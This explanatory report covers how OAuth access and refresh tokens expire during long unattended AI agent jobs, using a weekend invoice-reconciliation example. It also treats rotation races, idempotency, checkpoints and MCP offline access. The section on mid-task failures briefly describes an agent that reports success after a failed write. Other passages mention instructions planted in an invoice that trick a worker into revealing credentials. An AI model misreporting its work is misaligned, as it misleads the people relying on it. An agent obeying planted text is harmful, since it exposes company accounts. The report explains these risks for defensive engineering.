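# Credential lifetimes for long-running and background AI agents

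## What sets a credential's lifetime, and why do long tasks strain it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by calling other software. Before it can read a company's accounts or send an email, the agent needs a credential, a piece of data that the other software accepts as proof of permission. Security practice favours credentials that expire within minutes or hours, so that a lost one soon stops working. But agents now work through nights and weekends with nobody present to log in again.

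OAuth is the usual way to give software access to an account without handing over the password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) set out the protocol as an internet standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) incorporates later security advice and drops features that turned out to be insecure. It is still an Internet-Draft, a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It reached revision 16 on 3 September 2026.

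### How an agent gets access

Suppose an accountant wants an agent to reconcile a quarter's invoices by matching each one to its payments and ledger entries and correcting any differences. The job runs for 72 hours, from 17:00 on Friday to 17:00 on Monday. The agent uses only the company's accounting system, where it reads invoices, payments and ledger entries, and posts journal entries (dated records that move amounts between accounts). It has no permission to pay suppliers, change their bank details or delete anything. The accountant logs off when the job starts and returns at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later, when the agent still has eight hours of work to do.

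Under OAuth, access begins with the accountant and a browser:

1. The agent sends the accountant's browser to the authorization server, the system that records a user's permission and issues tokens under it. The request lists scopes, which are named limits on access such as "read invoices" or "post journal entries". OAuth defines no scopes of its own, so whoever runs the server has to.
2. The accountant logs in there and consents to the request. The agent never handles the password.
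3. The server records the authorization, the accountant's permission for this agent to use these resources, and sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, the credential it will show to the accounting system with each request. The server may add a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that only the authorization server accepts.
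5. When the access token expires, the agent presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. No person takes part in this step.

The authorization and the tokens are easy to confuse, but they can end at different times. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) explains that a refresh token only obtains access tokens under an existing permission and does not grant or renew that permission. This document is also an Internet-Draft (revision 03, 6 July 2026).

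Logging in also opens a session, the period during which a server treats the accountant's browser as logged in. The session can end while the authorization continues. The accountant may later have to re-authenticate, which means proving their identity again, or re-consent, which means renewing or changing the agent's permission. Typing a password again on Monday is re-authentication and gives the agent no new permission. If the accountant is still logged in and approves an extra scope, that is re-consent.

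### Four clocks

Four separate lengths of time decide whether the agent still has access at the end of its job.

| Clock | When it starts | Who sets its length | What restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-token expiry | When the server issues the token | The authorization server's operator | Nothing; the agent obtains a new token |
| Refresh-token idle timeout | When the server issues the refresh token | The authorization server's operator | Each use of the refresh token |
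| Expiry of the authorization | When the user consents | The user or the operator | The user's renewal of the permission |
| Length of the task | When the agent starts work | The work itself | Nothing |

The authorization server normally reports an access token's lifetime in seconds. Hardt and colleagues use 3,600 seconds (one hour) in their example and warn that the server may cancel the token sooner. The invoice job needs at least 72 one-hour tokens, so the agent must return to the authorization server at least 71 times after getting the first.

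An idle timeout is the longest a refresh token may go unused before it expires. In Watson's worked example, the idle timeout is seven days and the user has granted access for ten. On day 0, the server reports seven days left on the refresh token and ten on the authorization. If the client (OAuth's word for the software asking for access) uses the refresh token on day 2, the idle countdown resets to seven days, while the authorization has eight left. If the client does so again on day 7, both have three days left, because the refresh token may not outlast the authorization. If the client instead leaves the original refresh token unused for eight days, it gets an error, even though the authorization has two days left.

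These rules fit in two lines. Let *t* be the time of the latest token exchange, *a* the access token's lifetime, *I* the idle timeout and *E* the moment the authorization ends. Then:

- the access token works until the earlier of *t* + *a* and *E*;
- the refresh token works until the earlier of *t* + *I* and *E*.

Neither line includes the length of the task, *T*. A job that starts at time 0 can finish without a person's help only if *E* is at least *T* and the agent never goes longer than *I* without using the refresh token. If the accountant's company limits authorizations to two days, the invoice agent loses access at 17:00 on Sunday, even if it has just obtained a new token.

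Ordinary OAuth has no standard field the accountant could use to prevent this. The authorization request that Hardt and colleagues define has parameters for the client's identity, the return address, the scopes and some security checks, but none for how long the work will take. A developer could add one, but an authorization server must ignore request parameters it does not recognise, so the new parameter would work only if the client and server had agreed on it.

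An agent's access can also outlast its task. If the agent finishes on Saturday morning, nothing in the protocol ends its access. The standard revocation method cancels a single token (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, 2026, Internet-Draft, revision 02 as of August 2026), so an application that wanted to cancel everything belonging to one task would have to keep its own list of that task's tokens. The more basic question of whether an agent's identity should belong to a task is also open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for views on whether the data that identify an agent should be temporary, for example dependent on the task, or fixed. Some newer proposals would record the approved task itself as a "mission" with its own end.

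Proposals also differ on whether the agent should be able to see these time limits. Hardt and colleagues define no way to tell a client when its refresh token will expire, reasoning that the client could do nothing different with the information. Watson proposes two new fields in the server's response, one for the idle timeout and one for the time left on the authorization, so that software can warn its user in time. Watson's approach seems better for a weekend job, because an agent that receives "48 hours" at 17:00 on Friday can alert the accountant before the accountant leaves. However, the fields would only report the limits and would not let the agent state how long it needs.

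### Why credentials expire quickly

The basic kind of access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. Hardt and colleagues recommend short lifetimes to limit the harm when one leaks. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. If the token lasted for the whole invoice job, the thief could use it for 36 hours on average and 72 at most.

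Such leaks are common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes tokens and keys stored unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs. Agents add to the exposure because they carry credentials across many networks and tools. The post also blames static and long-lived tokens for numerous serious incidents over the years, without naming or counting them. It therefore supports short lifetimes in general, but not any particular number of minutes.

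Expiry limits the use of stolen credentials and ends access that people have granted and forgotten. Watson notes that a user may not know at the start how long they will use an application. Old credentials that still work also make it harder for the operator to replace cryptographic keys. If the accountant's permission never expired and nobody cancelled it, the agent could still use its refresh token to regain access and post new journal entries months after the quarter closed.

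Expiry also limits how long an outdated decision stays in force. Under OAuth, the authorization server applies the company's access rules when it creates an access token, and the accounting system can then just check that the token is valid. If the company withdraws the accountant's right to post journal entries on Saturday morning, a one-hour token that carries its own permissions will keep working for up to an hour, and a 72-hour one could work until Monday afternoon. An accounting system that checks every token with the authorization server can reject a cancelled token immediately, but each check requires an extra call.

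None of this stops a thief who acts within minutes. A better defence, which Hardt and colleagues recommend, is to bind the token to a cryptographic key so that a copy fails without the key. But the agent holds that key, so binding does not help if the agent itself goes wrong, whether through a mistake or through instructions that an attacker has planted in an invoice. Short expiry helps in that case only if somebody or something checks the agent's conduct before renewal, which an ordinary refresh token does not require.

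### The person OAuth expects nearby

Short lifetimes are a minor inconvenience when the user is at the screen. Hardt and colleagues write that when a refresh token ends, for whatever reason, the client can get new tokens only by restarting the whole OAuth process. For the invoice agent, this means the accountant has to log in through a browser. That might take a minute at 14:00 on a weekday, but at 03:00 on Sunday the agent could wait up to 30 hours unless someone reaches the accountant another way.

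Chen and colleagues point out that OAuth mostly expects a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start, whereas an agent's task may run for hours, days or indefinitely, and the permissions it needs may emerge only along the way. Their draft argues from scenarios, so it shows how the problem arises but not how often. In one scenario, Alice asks an assistant on Monday morning to plan a picnic. By Tuesday afternoon, it has found a park and needs permission to book. Alice is reachable, but she sees only a bare list of permissions, a day after the conversation that would explain them, and she may have trouble telling the request from a phishing attempt. The user therefore has to be reachable and also remember what the request is for.

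An unexpected loss of access is most disruptive for software that works in the background. Watson's examples are travel and task managers that read a user's calendar or inbox, and the same reasoning applies to the invoice agent.

Teams may be tempted to use credentials that do not expire. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that give access to a service and often have no end date. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. These figures do not show that expiry drove anyone to shared keys. Convenience may explain most of their use, since NIST says long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent running. Still, a team whose weekend jobs keep losing access has one more reason to use such a key, and it then loses the protections that short expiry was meant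 to provide.

### How long agents run with nobody watching

How serious the strain is depends on how long agents run, but several well-known figures measure the difficulty of the work a model can do, not its running time. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates how long a human would need for tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figure that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A model may need far less time than a person for the same task, or far more if it has to wait for other systems, and a token expires by the wall clock in either case.

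In early 2026, Anthropic contrasted METR's estimate, then nearly five hours of human work, with its own data, in a passage that the website Ftrain quotes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile turn (one stretch of work before control returns to the user) lasted about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the 99.9th percentile rose from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then dipped and recovered. On those figures, a fresh one-hour access token would have outlasted nearly every turn, so short expiry was hardly a problem for this kind of interactive work.

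Agents that researchers set up to work alone run for much longer. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours before producing a draft paper. The human only supplied an API key and opened the terminal, and the logs contain no requests for permission. Usage limits also forced pauses, which added up to 6.3 hours in one run. These pauses count towards a credential's lifetime.

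Agents can work for tens of hours with some help from the surrounding software. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers restarted its session every hour, kept its files between restarts, and sent an automatic message to continue whenever it stopped. When an agent runs this way, no single process lasts for the whole job, so the agent must find or obtain a working credential after each restart.

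An agent can also keep running after it has stopped working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days. In 14 of the 158 Astra model runs they reviewed (about 9%), the agent appeared to finish and then slept for some of the remaining time. A rule that kept credentials valid for as long as an agent was running would have kept them valid while these agents slept.

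The largest figure comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, nearly 88% more than on 7 April 2026. This total excludes batch jobs and combines the hours of agents working in parallel, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock. It does not show that any single run lasted that long.

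Some unattended work consists of short runs that recur for months. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that has started a coding session five times a day since the summer, roughly 750 sessions if it never missed one. Holloran reviews the results before accepting them. In this one developer's account, each session could use a brief credential, but the permission behind it has to last for months. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that started work on tasks it chose itself once the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes.

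The longest single tasks may be in business processes. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) describes agents for complex tasks that take days or weeks, such as purchasing, and treats waiting for people and other systems as part of the job. The invoice reconciliation is a task of this kind. It lasts 72 hours, about six times the active hours of the longest of the five research runs, and the accountant will be away for nearly nine-tenths of that time.

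## What goes wrong when a credential expires mid-task?

The invoice agent reaches its first credential expiry at 18:00 on Friday, an hour after the accountant logs off. Suppose it runs as five workers, parallel copies of the agent that each process a fifth of the invoices and share one set of tokens. When a worker next requests a payment record from the accounting system, it gets a 401 error, the web's standard code for a request without valid credentials.

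An expired credential is usually harmless because the software around the model gets a new access token and repeats the request without notifying the model. For example, IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, checks the stored access token each time an agent calls an outside tool. If the token has expired, the platform gets a new one and retries the call.

That only works if the agent has a refresh token. According to IBM, when a tool fails after the first expiry, it is most often because nobody requested offline access (permission to keep obtaining access tokens while the user is not logged in) at the start. A connection to Jira, Atlassian's work-tracking service, then works for an hour, and after that every call fails. Adding the missing permission to the settings does not help until the user authorizes the connection again. In the invoice job, a setting that someone missed at 17:00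 would cause its first error at 18:00, and only the accountant could fix it.

### When the agent misreads the error

Some services state clearly that a credential has expired. In *Token Expired*, Glean, which makes workplace search software, documents a 401 error that carries the code "token_expired" and advice to retry with a fresh token. Other services return errors under HTTP code 200, which normally means success. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code records a bug with such servers, including Slack's, in which Claude Code never asked the user to log in again after the refresh token expired.

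Software can also treat a permanent failure as temporary and keep retrying. A network fault may clear by itself, but an expired or revoked refresh token will not start working again. Traut's *Improved token refresh handling*, a change to OpenAI's Codex, explains that the program had handled these token failures as if they were temporary. After the change, it stops retrying and gives the user a clearer message. If the invoice agent stops at once, an alert can go out on Friday evening. If it keeps retrying, the only sign of the failure might be a long log that someone finds on Monday.

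A language model may also try to work around the failure. Suppose the tool that fetches payments turns the 401 error into an empty list. The agent may conclude that the company never paid an invoice and post an entry that restores the debt. tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* describes a related case in which an agent fails to write a record, decides that the steps that succeeded were enough, and reports success. The blog post names no real incident, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing that it is common. Two precautions take little work. The tool should return expiry as a distinct error, and the surrounding software should refuse to mark the job complete while a failed step remains.

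### Half-finished changes to the ledger

If a worker was only reading when its token expired, it can read again, but writing is riskier. Suppose a correction takes two journal entries, one that reverses a wrong amount of €1,200 and one that posts the right amount of €2,100. If the token expires between them, the ledger contains only the reversal. If no worker can get a new token, the accounts stay that way all weekend.

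Servers check the credential first, so a write that gets a 401 has normally had no effect, and the worker can safely send it again. A write that gets no answer is harder to handle, because the connection may have dropped before the entry reached the accounting system or after the system posted it, and the worker cannot tell which. The same uncertainty may arise if a worker loses its login and shuts down before recording its last write. If the worker sends the entry again on Monday, the ledger may show the €1,200 reversed twice.

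An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique label that the agent attaches to a write, such as "invoice 4812, reversal". The accounting system stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the first result and posts nothing new.

The agent has to choose the key before its first attempt and save it with the exact entry, because a model that recalculates the correction on Monday might get a different amount. The accounting system has to support such keys and store them for long enough. An entry first sent at 18:00 on Friday is 63 hours old by 09:00 on Monday, so a system that deleted keys after a day would post it twice. If the system doesn't support such keys, the agent can search the ledger for its own reference number before it posts. That adds a request to each write, and two workers could still both search, find nothing and post.

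### How two workers can lock out all five

Refreshing creates its own problem when workers share a refresh token. A thief who copies that token can keep using it to obtain access tokens. RFC 9700, the IETF's 2025 guidance on OAuth security, therefore requires a defence for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret, such as apps that run in a browser. The authorization server must either bind the refresh token to a cryptographic key held by one copy of the program or use rotation, which means replacing the token at each use and invalidating the old one.

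Rotation exposes theft because the thief and the real client hold the same token. Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1. Whoever uses R1 first receives its replacement, R2. When the other party presents R1, the server detects that it has already been replaced. The server cannot determine which party is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token, and the real client has to get a new authorization from the user.

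Auth0 and Okta, which sell login services, go further than this minimum. Auth0 revokes the whole token family, meaning every refresh token that descends from the first one (*Refresh Token Rotation*). Okta also cancels all access tokens issued since the user logged in (*Refresh access tokens*).

Five honest workers can produce the same pattern as a theft:

1. At 18:00, the shared access token expires. Workers 1 and 2 both get a 401, and both read R1 from the shared store.
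2. Worker 1 sends R1. The server returns a new access token and R2, and retires R1.
3. Half a second later, worker 2 sends R1.
4. The server treats this as theft and revokes the whole family, including R2.
5. Under Auth0's rules, the new access token still works until 19:00. Under Okta's, the server cancels it at once.
6. No worker can get another token until the accountant logs in at 09:00 on Monday, unless someone reaches the accountant sooner.

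Even under Auth0's rules, the job stops for 62 hours. It has done at most two hours of work and has 70 left, so it finishes at 07:00 on Thursday instead of 17:00 on Monday.

A long job gives the race many chances to happen. If each of the job's 71 refreshes has an independent chance *p* of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^71. For an illustrative *p* of 1%, that is 51%.

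A single worker can also lock itself out. If the server's reply to the first request gets lost, the worker never receives R2 and will naturally try R1 again, but R1 has already stopped working. SynapseAI's *OAuth refresh token invalidated after gateway restart* describes a version of this in OpenClaw, an agent platform. A restart interrupted a refresh after the old token had been used up but before the program had saved the new one. SynapseAI is a website that republishes bug reports about agents with suggested fixes.

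These failures happen only on servers that rotate refresh tokens. By default, Okta rotates them for apps that run in a browser but returns the same refresh token each time for mobile and server-side web apps. A team can check in advance whether its agent is exposed.

### What users of coding agents have reported

The public evidence is mostly incident reports and bug fixes. It shows that current agents do lose access in this way, but not in what share of runs.

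OpenAI has documented the problem in most detail. *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, its guide to running Codex in automated jobs, lists the situations in which a person must log in again, including when another machine or a parallel job "rotated the token first". *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a change to the Codex code, addresses continued reports of an error that the refresh token "was already used". Codex already had a recovery routine that re-read the saved tokens before requesting new ones, and the change added the same check to a part of the program that lacked it.

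The same change describes a failure in which the two refreshes can be far apart in time. Two copies of Codex, one busy and one idle, hold the same tokens in memory. The user then logs in to another account, which overwrites the shared file. The busy copy refreshes its token but does not save the result, because the file now belongs to the other account. When the idle copy later gets a task, its refresh token no longer works. An invoice worker that spent three hours on a difficult supplier could similarly present an outdated token.

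Users of Claude Code describe similar trouble. In SynapseAI's *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session*, starting three or four parallel agents sometimes logs out the session that started them. The suggested workaround is to run no more than three and start them 30 seconds apart. SynapseAI's *Frequent re-authentication required* suggests only closing old sessions or switching to an API key and paying separately for use. SynapseAI's *RFC: Prevent parallel auth kickout* lists seven related reports and claims, without data, that the problem affects everyone who runs concurrent sessions on macOS. All three are second-hand copies of users' diagnoses, so the symptoms are more trustworthy than the explanations.

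Another report, *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, describes a May 2026 version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. With about four windows open, at least one connection to an outside tool required a new login within 24 hours. The reporter said Cursor remained usable. Logging in again is a nuisance for someone at a desk, but the login request could stop an unattended job.

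Sometimes the authorization server is at fault. OpenAI's *Increased login issues* (2025) reported a problem with refresh tokens that may have logged some users out. OpenAI resolved the incident 66 minutes after the first notice, but any users who had been logged out still had to log in again. A one-hour fault on a Friday evening could therefore stop an unattended job for the whole weekend.

### Refreshing before expiry

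An agent can avoid most 401 errors by replacing the access token before it expires. The tianpan.co post recommends replacing it after 70–80% of its lifetime. It also recommends one refresh and one retry if a 401 still arrives, since a server can cancel a token early and clocks can be out of sync. With one-hour tokens, refreshing every 45 minutes would increase the invoice job's refreshes from 71 to 95.

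Very short-lived tokens need frequent refreshing. Claude Code used to refresh five-minute tokens before every request, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Anthropic's announcements. It now uses short-lived tokens for half their lifetime before refreshing them. A 72-hour task using five-minute tokens would still need 1,727 refreshes, each of which would depend on the authorization server being available.

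Early refresh does not prevent the race, because five workers with the same timer may all send R1 at the same moment. One group of Claude Code users avoided this by forcing a refresh before each batch of parallel runs, so that the batch finished before the token expired. A 72-hour job would have to stop all its workers at every refresh to use that method.

Since 4 November 2026, unattended runs of Claude Code have reported the date a stored login expires, and their text output includes a warning from ten days before that date (Anthropic, 2026). Like the fields Watson proposes, this gives the user time to act before leaving the agent unattended, but it gives no advance warning of a revocation.

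### One process that refreshes for every worker

The race disappears if only one process can use the refresh token at a time. Within a single program, a simple lock is enough. Workers on several machines need a lock that they all share, and they have to use it in the right order:

1. Take the lock.
2. Read the stored tokens again.
3. If another worker has already replaced them, release the lock and use the new ones.
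4. Otherwise refresh, save both new tokens and release the lock.

The second step is easy to leave out, but without it, worker 2 waits for worker 1 to finish and then sends the outdated R1. Re-reading without a lock is not enough either, because two workers can both read R1 before either has replaced it.

Locks can also fail. A lock needs a time limit so that a crashed worker doesn't block the others forever, but if a slow refresh outlasts the limit, a second worker acquires the lock. One developer in an Atlassian forum thread described a lock that expired after three seconds, which would fail whenever the authorization server took four seconds to respond.

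A cleaner design keeps the refresh token in a small separate service, which gives the workers only access tokens. This also improves security, because if a planted instruction in an invoice tricks a worker into revealing its credentials, the attacker gets at most an hour's access. But all five workers now depend on that service, and it still cannot recover by itself if a reply from the authorization server is lost.

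### A grace period for the old token

Only the authorization server can fix the problem caused by a lost reply. Some servers do so by accepting the old refresh token for a short time after rotation, which also solves the problem for worker 2 in the race. Okta allows a grace period of 0 to 60 seconds, with a default of 30.

Whether this helps parallel workers depends on what the server does with the second request. Under Ory's *Graceful refresh token rotation*, each use of R1 within the period returns its own new tokens, so worker 1 can continue with R2 and worker 2 with R3. Under WSO2's *Refresh tokens*, the server revokes R2 when worker 2 obtains R3, so worker 1 fails at its next refresh. Both approaches suit a single client that lost a reply, but only Ory's suits several workers.

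Ory lets the operator cap how many times a client may reuse the old token, and its example sets the cap at three. If five workers all sent R1, the first would use it normally and the other four would reuse it. The fourth reuse would exceed the cap and trigger the revocation that the grace period was meant to prevent.

Even a long grace period for reusing an old token may not be enough. In *OAuth rotating tokens*, szn, an Atlassian plug-in developer, describes repeated invalid-token errors even though Atlassian allowed reuse for ten minutes. Opening one page could set off 50 parallel requests, and szn suspected that a delayed request was arriving with the old token after others had already replaced it. szn did not confirm the cause, and the case is older than most coding agents, but the fix is still useful. After such an error, szn's program reads its database again in case another request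 has already saved a working token.

A grace period weakens security because a thief can use it too. In the IETF mailing list thread *Rotating RTs and grace periods*, Aaron (2021) called the feature a bad idea for security but noted that many Okta customers ask for it because mobile networks are unreliable. Neil Madden, who started the thread, argued that an attacker can often see when a client contacts the authorization server, even if the traffic is encrypted, and send a stolen token just afterwards. The invoice job's 71 grace periods of 60 seconds total only 71 minutes in 72 hours, but an attacker who can time the request needs just one. Madden also worried that banning grace periods would push developers towards worse workarounds. Curity's authorization server leaves the grace period off by default, and its settings guide, *Refresh-token-revocation (Section)*, advises keeping it as short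 as retries require.

### Separate tokens, or no rotation

If each worker gets its refresh token from a separate authorization, no worker can invalidate another's token. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep one credential file for each machine or each queue of sequential jobs, and never to share a file between parallel jobs. The accountant would have to authorize five workers at 17:00, and the company would have five secrets to protect. A sixth worker that started on Saturday night would have no token.

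Some services may not allow several logins at once. An Atlassian user reports that connecting a second Claude client disconnects the first (DustinLiu, 2026, *How can I avoid having to re-authenticate when using multiple Claude clients*). OpenAI recommends API keys for most automated Codex jobs. These keys don't need to be refreshed, but they lack the protection of a short expiry.

The other solution is to stop rotating refresh tokens. The OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (2025), a set of OAuth rules used in open banking, forbids rotation except in extraordinary circumstances such as moving to new infrastructure. The profile covers only confidential clients, which can prove their identity to the server, and requires access tokens bound to the client's key. It explains that under those conditions, rotation adds no security and causes trouble whenever a client fails to receive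 or store the new token. Postnikov's *Implementer's Guide* (2025) says rotation is known to make clients lose access that users have already granted.

This looks like the best arrangement for a company that runs the invoice agent on its own servers. The refresh token stays the same, so the five workers cannot invalidate it for one another. But the company has to protect the agent's key. If a thief copied both the key and the refresh token, the company also couldn't detect the theft by noticing a second use of an old token, as it could with rotation.

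### Saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved record of a job's progress. It cannot restore access, but it lets the agent continue from where it stopped once the accountant has logged in. In the Apple forum thread *Claude keeps logging out*, a user without a checkpoint reports that Xcode, Apple's programming tool, crashed while Claude was working, and that both the login and the session history were gone afterwards. The changes were left partly complete and were harder to undo.

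For each invoice, the agent should save the planned entry and its idempotency key before posting, and the result afterwards. On Monday it can resend any entry without a recorded result, using the same key. An automatic retry without this record might repeat work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not retry after certain connection failures if the model has already completed a tool call in its response.

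The checkpoint should not contain the refresh token. OpenAI's guide warns that restoring an old credential file can leave Codex unable to refresh, and if the server rotates refresh tokens, the restored token could look stolen. Tokens should be kept in a separate store that always holds the latest version.

Checkpoints also take up storage, and the company has to protect the financial data in them. Somebody may have changed the ledger by Monday, so the agent must re-read each unfinished invoice before it acts on an old plan. Saving more often adds overhead but reduces the work repeated after a lockout. If each of the five workers saves after every invoice, each has to repeat at most one. If they save once an hour, they may have to redo up to five worker-hours of matching.

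## Are refresh tokens long-lived credentials in disguise?

Most fixes for mid-task expiry depend on a refresh token. If the invoice agent's refresh token works for 90 days, the agent in effect has 90 days of access, renewed an hour at a time. Whether that is safer than a single 90-day credential depends on who can get the refresh token and what the authorization server does each time the agent uses it.

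### How an agent asks for offline access

OAuth lets a server issue refresh tokens but gives the client no standard way to ask for one. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, added a way. In the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the client requests a scope called `offline_access`. For the invoice agent, this happens at 17:00 on Friday:

1. The agent adds `offline_access` to its usual scopes. It also sets a field called `prompt` to "consent", which makes the server show a consent screen.
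2. The accountant agrees that the agent may have access while the accountant is logged off. The server must always obtain this consent, and one that it saved on an earlier occasion is not always enough.
3. The server issues a refresh token that keeps working after the accountant logs off.

The request can fail without an error. *offline_access prior consent and application_type*, an issue report about the standard, quotes the rule that a server must ignore the request if the consent setting is missing and no other condition permits offline access. The rest of the login still succeeds, so the agent has a working access token but perhaps no refresh token, and nobody notices until the 401 error at 18:00. A developer can prevent this by starting the job only if the server's reply contains a refresh token.

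A refresh token does not prove that an agent has offline access, because the OpenID Foundation allows servers to issue refresh tokens for other purposes. *Add scope for offline access*, an early discussion of the idea, describes a system in which an ordinary refresh token lasts only as long as the login session, so logging out revokes it. In that system, `offline_access` removes the link to the session. An invoice agent with an ordinary refresh token would lose access when the accountant logged out.

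### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. MCP authorization builds on OAuth, but until this year the protocol gave little guidance on refresh tokens.

Dawson (2026) set out to fix that in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (SEP-2207, now final). Dawson observed that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, were not requesting `offline_access` because they could not tell whether an authorization server supported or required it. In Arcade's *MCP refresh token gap*, Dawson recalls that some clients never asked for a refresh token, so Arcade's software never issued them one.

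The current MCP specification, released on 28 July 2026, includes these rules for clients that want refresh tokens:

- They must keep refresh tokens confidential, both in storage and in transit.
- They should list refresh tokens among the methods they support when they register.
- They may request `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it as a supported scope.
- They must not assume that they will receive a refresh token.

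An MCP server, which here would be the software that gives the agent access to the accounting system, should not list `offline_access` among the scopes it requires. Reading an invoice requires only an access token. The client gets its next access token from the authorization server, without involving the MCP server.

Dawson considered and rejected having authorization servers issue refresh tokens to every client, partly because some clients cannot store them safely. Dawson also warned that clients describe their own abilities when they register, so a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lasting access. Suggested defences include lists of approved domains and checks on a client's reputation.

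The new guidance, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as a clearer framework for long-running agent work, makes offline access easier to obtain. It sets no limit on how long that access lasts and doesn't require the authorization server to check anything about the agent's task at renewal, so operators have to decide on the limit and any checks. Aembit's *Refresh token support for MCP authorization flows* (2026), for example, describes an MCP authorization server with a setting for the absolute lifetime of refresh tokens.

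### Why an active agent may never lose access

Without an absolute expiry, an idle timeout affects only clients that stop using their tokens. Under a 90-day timeout, a client can keep access for years by exchanging its refresh token once every 89 days. The invoice agent refreshes every hour, so its countdown would never fall below 89 days and 23 hours.

Idle timeouts help clear out abandoned applications, but they depend on whether someone is using the credential, which is a poor guide to whether the user still needs the agent to have it. A thief who refreshes a stolen token every month also counts as active. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens, stolen from the sales chat tool Salesloft Drift to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

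A refresh token may also allow more than the access token issued with it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves three scopes: reading a profile, reading payments and making payments. The server issues a one-hour access token that can only read the profile, and a refresh token that covers all three scopes. When the client later has to make a payment, it exchanges the refresh token for a five-minute access token with the payment scope, without the user having to approve anything again.

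OAuth already permits this arrangement, but the client has no reliable way to know about it. In the first version of an Internet-Draft (revision 00, 24 July 2026), Parecki proposes a new field, `refresh_token_scope`, that lists everything the refresh token covers.

The invoice agent could use the same method. It spends most of the weekend reading, so its ordinary access tokens could carry only "read invoices". Before each batch of corrections, it would get a five-minute token for posting journal entries. A thief who copied an access token could then usually only read the accounts, but could post entries with a copied refresh token. That makes the refresh token the credential most worth stealing, so Parecki strongly recommends binding it to a cryptographic key.

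Some refresh tokens in use today are broader still. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, a Microsoft refresh token is tied to one combination of user and client but not to a particular service, so the client can use it to get access tokens for any service where it has permission.

### What five providers allow

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, is replacing its permanent offline access tokens with expiring ones. Shopify's *Offline access tokens now support expiry and refresh* introduced an optional version that lasts 60 minutes and comes with a refresh token. Since 1 April 2026, all new public apps have had to use the expiring version. From 1 January 2027, older public apps that still use permanent tokens will get authentication errors, according to Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for all public apps*. Custom apps are exempt, so an agent that a developer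 sets up as a custom app can still have a permanent token.

Shopify's reason for expiring tokens is that a leaked permanent token works indefinitely, whereas an expiring one limits the damage to 60 minutes. That limit holds if only the access token leaks. But Shopify's *Migrate to expiring offline access tokens* tells developers to store the access token and the refresh token from the same reply, and a thief who copies that record gets both. Mantle's *Handling Shopify expiring offline access tokens* gives the refresh token's lifetime as 90 days, and Essenify's *Simple Guide to Shopify Expiring Access Tokens* describes those 90 days as an inactivity window. A thief who can also pass Shopify's checks on the client may be able to do damage for much longer than an hour.

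Other providers have similar limits. The table draws on documentation from Google and Microsoft, GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, and Slack's *Using token rotation*. Google's idle timeout comes from Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*. "None listed" means the documentation gives no such limit.

| Provider | Access token | Idle timeout | Absolute expiry |
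|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Limited, no figure listed | 6 months | None for most apps; 7 days for most apps in "Testing" status |
| Microsoft | 1 hour by default | 90 days for most apps | 24 hours for apps that run in a browser |
| GitHub | 8 hours | 6 months | None listed |
| Slack | 12 hours | None listed | None listed |
| Shopify | 60 minutes | 90 days | None listed |

Microsoft and GitHub give these periods as the lifetime of a single refresh token. Each exchange returns a new refresh token, so in practice the limit works as an idle timeout. Microsoft makes an exception for apps that run in a browser. Their new refresh tokens expire at the same time as the first, so the user's browser has to return to the login page after 24 hours.

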